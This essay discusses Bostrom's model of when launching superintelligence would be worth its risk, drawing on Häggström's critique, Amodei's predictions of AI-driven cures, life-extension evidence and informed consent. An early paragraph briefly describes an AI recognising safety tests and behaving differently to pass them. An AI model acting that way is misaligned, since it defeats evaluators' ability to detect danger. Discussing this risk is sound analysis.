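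Bostrom then adds safety tests, each of which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. At the start, researchers have no idea whether the risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, so their average estimate is 50 per cent. Passing an immediate test would lower that estimate to about 20 per cent, and failing would raise it to about 80. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails. Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

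Real tests may also be misleading. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that dangerous tendencies could arise in training and go undetected in testing, because models behave differently in different circumstances. In Bostrom's model, the most dangerous systems fail tests most often, but if an AI could recognise a test and wanted to pass it, the systems that passed might be the most dangerous.

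### The old, the young and the badly off

Older people have reason to want an earlier launch than younger people do. Suppose again that safety research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with eight years to live would do best to launch at any risk below about 70 per cent, while someone with sixty years to live would do best to wait until the risk fell to about 23 per cent. If the risk were now 50 per cent, the older person would want to launch today and the younger one to wait nearly fifteen years.

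Many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this strengthens the case for an earlier launch, because sick, old and poor people have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them would die before the odds improved. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, so their youth is not a reason to prefer a later launch.

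Bostrom considers the opposing view that a life is like a cup, full at about seventy, so further years add little. On that view the young would have the stronger claim, since they might lose their normal share of life, and the best launch date would be considerably later. He replies that old age seems to offer little mainly because it now brings illness, pain and loneliness, which successful treatment would remove. This is convincing about the value of a healthy ninetieth year, but it does not show who is worst off. If a launch failed, a four-year-old would have had only four years, far fewer than any of the old people whose deaths the launch was meant to prevent. Giving priority to whoever ends up worst off is therefore a reason for caution.

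### People who do not exist yet

The impersonal view gives a very different answer, which Bostrom had already worked out in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). That paper estimates how many people could live if humanity spread through the local supercluster of galaxies. Even if they all had biological bodies, each second of delay in settling it would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. Safety still matters more than speed on this view, because galaxies last for billions of years. Arriving a little late would waste only a tiny fraction of what is available, while extinction would waste all of it. If the future could last a billion years, 1 per cent of it would be ten million years, so Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

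That comparison leaves out the risk that a war or an engineered disease destroys humanity during the delay. To include it, one can replace the yearly risk of death in the timing model with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, the launch risk starts at 50 per cent, and safety research removes 5 per cent of the remaining launch risk each year. Humanity would then have the best chance of survival if it waited about 64 years, until the launch risk was about 2 per cent. Under the same assumptions about safety, the best wait was 8.8 years when the model counted only the life expectancy of existing people.

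The 2026 paper surprised some people who knew Bostrom for his work on existential risk. But *Astronomical Waste* had already argued that someone who holds a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, because people alive today need to survive until the benefits arrive. Its main argument gives priority to safety because it also counts people who might live in the future.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), thinks Bostrom's choice of view lets him avoid responsibility for his conclusion. If anyone objects that it is reckless, Bostrom can say he was only calculating what one view implies. Häggström replies that Bostrom still chose to publish this calculation first and to leave future generations to later work that may never appear.

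It is reasonable to work out the consequences of a view without holding it, and Bostrom states clearly that the argument counts only people alive now. But a reader who remembers only the surgery comparison or the harbour slogan will forget that restriction. It is also an odd restriction for a public decision. A child due to be born next year is left out of this year's calculation but will count as much as anyone else in next year's. Most parents and governments plan for children who do not exist yet, though rarely for people a million years away.

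### Whether the extra years would arrive

The calculations assume that a successful superintelligence could stop ageing. The most detailed public argument that AI could transform medicine is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Amodei, who is one of the people building it. He describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He predicts that it could make the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. By then, he expects reliable treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, reductions of 95 per cent or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150.

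Amodei's main argument is that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that scientists could often have made them years earlier. Biologists had known about the natural form of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. This suggests that cleverer researchers would make such discoveries sooner. But Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. Cells and animals take time to grow, and some experiments have to be done in sequence, so he doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year.

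His case for a doubled lifespan is weaker. He notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend". But he acknowledges that much of that gain came from preventing early deaths, mostly in childhood, and that this is a different task from slowing ageing. He also cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and turtles that live for 200 years. The rat results are relevant, though many treatments that work in rodents fail in people. The turtles show only that long lives are possible in some animals.

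The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues were much less hopeful in 2024. Using death rates from some of the world's longest-lived populations, they found that life expectancy had risen more slowly since 1990 than before. They judged radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine could slow ageing itself. Curing one disease at a time would not be enough, because old people saved from one illness soon die of another. These findings are strong evidence against extrapolating from the twentieth century. They are much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because Amodei and Bostrom expect it to make slowing ageing possible.

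Testing would take time even if the discoveries came quickly. A new drug often takes about ten years to go from its first human trial to approval, and most are never approved. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months because the benefit was so clear. But a vaccine trial can show a benefit within months, while ageing takes decades. He therefore thinks researchers most need reliable biological measures of ageing, so that they can tell early whether a treatment is working.

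Bostrom's basic model leaves out this delay and assumes that the risk of death drops as soon as the launch succeeds. If treatment took another twenty years to reach people, about 39 per cent of them would die first at the model's death rate. Those deaths would be a terrible loss, but they would lower the highest risk worth taking only from 97 to about 95 per cent, because a life expectancy of 1,400 years is so much longer than one of 40. For the same reason, even a modest chance of such a lifespan is enough to make a large gamble worthwhile. It is therefore hard to defeat the person-affecting argument by doubting that the medicine would work, unless one is nearly certain that it would fail.

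Amodei himself is less confident about the longest lives. He says that once people live to 150, they may reach "escape velocity", where medicine adds years faster than people use them up, but he doesn't guarantee that biology permits this. Without escape velocity, his prediction supports the 117 years in the table, not the 1,400.

### A safer way to treat ageing

Researchers can work on ageing without building a superintelligence, including with AI designed for narrow tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has already won its creators a Nobel Prize, and nobody expects it to pose the risks of a superintelligence. Bostrom's opening choice, between superintelligence and the present death rate, leaves out such alternatives. Their availability weakens the case for taking the risk, just as a less dangerous treatment weakens the case for surgery.

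If there were a safer way to extend life, the risk worth taking on superintelligence would be much lower. Suppose ordinary medicine had an even chance of giving people now alive the same 1,400 years. They would then live an average of 720 years without superintelligence, so launching it would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 49 per cent.

Bostrom treats this possibility mostly as a variation on his main model. He says that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, they might reasonably wait fifty years for safer AI, because the wait would carry no more risk of death than one of less than ten years does now. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if AGI takes several decades to arrive. He doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because treatments would still have to go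 through trials and reach billions of people.

He may be right about the speed, but the argument from daily deaths also supports spending much more on ageing research, whatever happens with superintelligence. Each success would save lives and reduce the pressure to launch a dangerous system early. Someone who cites 170,000 deaths a day only to oppose a pause in AI development, and shows no interest in other ageing research, is not taking those deaths very seriously.

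Some transhumanists also arrange to have their bodies frozen when they die, in the hope that later technology will revive them. If this worked, fewer of the deaths during a delay in building superintelligence would be permanent. But few people have signed up, and nobody knows whether it works.

### How AI developers use the promise of cures

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei offers the cures as a reason for hope, without calculating how many deaths would justify how much risk. He says he concentrates on risks because they are all that stands between people and a very good future, but that fear is not enough to motivate people, who also need "something we're fighting for". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he describes the dangers as a rite of passage for humanity. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and says there is "a hugely better world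 on the other side".

He also calls this rite of passage inevitable. If it is, the cures can console people but cannot justify building the technology, because nobody can choose not to build it. If developers could choose to wait, the cures might justify going ahead, but someone would have to weigh them against the danger. A company making that case would need to say how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and why the benefits could not come more safely.

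More recently, Amodei has sounded more confident. Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, quotes a video in which he says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past", and that he thinks this will take less than a decade. In another video, he says it might take five, ten or fifteen years, and "we're going to try to do it as fast as we can". In 2024 he warned against treating technological goals in religious terms and against AI leaders who talk like prophets. His phrase "an age of miracles", from the first video, is hard to reconcile with that warning.

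Torres argues that the cures are marketing and that the real aim is to replace the human condition with a posthuman one. They compare Amodei's hope for "biological freedom", under which people would control their weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes, to the transhumanists' morphological freedom. The comparison is fair, but Amodei listed this hope alongside the cures, so he was not hiding it, and giving people control over their own bodies does not amount to replacing them. Torres's point about emphasis is stronger. Almost everybody wants a cure for cancer, but far fewer people have ever asked to live to 150, and wanting the cure does not mean supporting a serious risk for the sake of a longer life.

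### What people would agree to

Many people would not risk death for a very long life. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin toss in which heads doubles their remaining years and tails kills them. He therefore assumes that each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before, and takes a middle value for this decline from studies of health choices. With that value and no discounting, someone with 40 years left would refuse a coin toss between death and 80 years but accept one between death and 102. Many people would surely refuse that too. Studies of choices between ordinary lifespans may be a very poor guide to how people value centuries of life.

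Häggström expects that most ordinary people would refuse to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and would find the offer absurd. One could reply that they are confused about their own interests, but he considers it unacceptable paternalism to gamble with their lives on that basis.

People also care about other people's lives. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But this treats each death separately. A grandmother might gladly risk her own life for a chance at another century and still refuse to risk the whole family at once, because she wants somebody to survive.

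Death is also the worst outcome in these models. The general rule assumes that life after a successful launch is worth living, but a superintelligence might keep people alive in misery or help a small group rule everyone else permanently. If life after the launch were bad enough, living for 1,400 years would be worse than dying sooner.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that one could treat the risk as the fraction of the population that dies at launch, which leads to another objection. If a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the simple rule would favour it. Most people would find this monstrous. Yet a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies seems even worse to anybody who cares at all about future generations, because in the first case there would certainly be survivors,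 who could have descendants.

Bostrom has replied that the simple model was meant to show only when life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He therefore goes on to add discounting, risk aversion and the distribution of benefits. He also suggests that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. Some people object to unequal results as well as unequal chances, which would count against saving a lucky few.

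His reply about the 97 per cent is correct, but his basic timing model still recommends launching at 32 per cent in one ordinary case, and the same comparison applies there. The distinction between killing and allowing to die is a better defence for a bystander than for a developer, who has to build the system and switch it on. The appeal to equality is the weakest reply, because it would treat the absence of survivors as a point in a catastrophe's favour.

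Häggström mainly demands informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which might go too far, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom does not mention consent. The surgery comparison makes the omission more noticeable, because operating on an unwilling patient would be a crime even if it was in the patient's interest.

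A majority vote would be much better than a decision by a few companies, but it isn't consent in the medical sense. If 60 per cent of patients on a ward agreed to a dangerous operation, the surgeon still could not operate on the other 40 per cent. One argument for building superintelligence is that a ban also affects people who never agreed to it, including the dying, who may lose their only chance. But people do not normally have the right to endanger others to save themselves. If a man will die within a year unless a factory makes a drug for him, he has every reason to want it made. But if making it has a 20 per cent chance of blowing up the town, his neighbours are entitled to refuse.

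Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later attempts, move the work to less careful countries or to the military, or become permanent. It might also let computing power build up, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. He prefers that a leading company use up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends when competitors catch up. He sees more danger in a government moratorium and a different mix of dangers in an international ban. A ban might prevent secret military work, but it might also become permanent or require oppressive enforcement.

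These worries about how governments might carry out a pause are reasonable, and they would also matter on the impersonal view. But they do not show that a company may run the risk without asking the people who would bear it. A person can use Bostrom's calculation to judge how much danger they might sensibly accept for a longer life, but it gives nobody else the authority to accept that danger for them.
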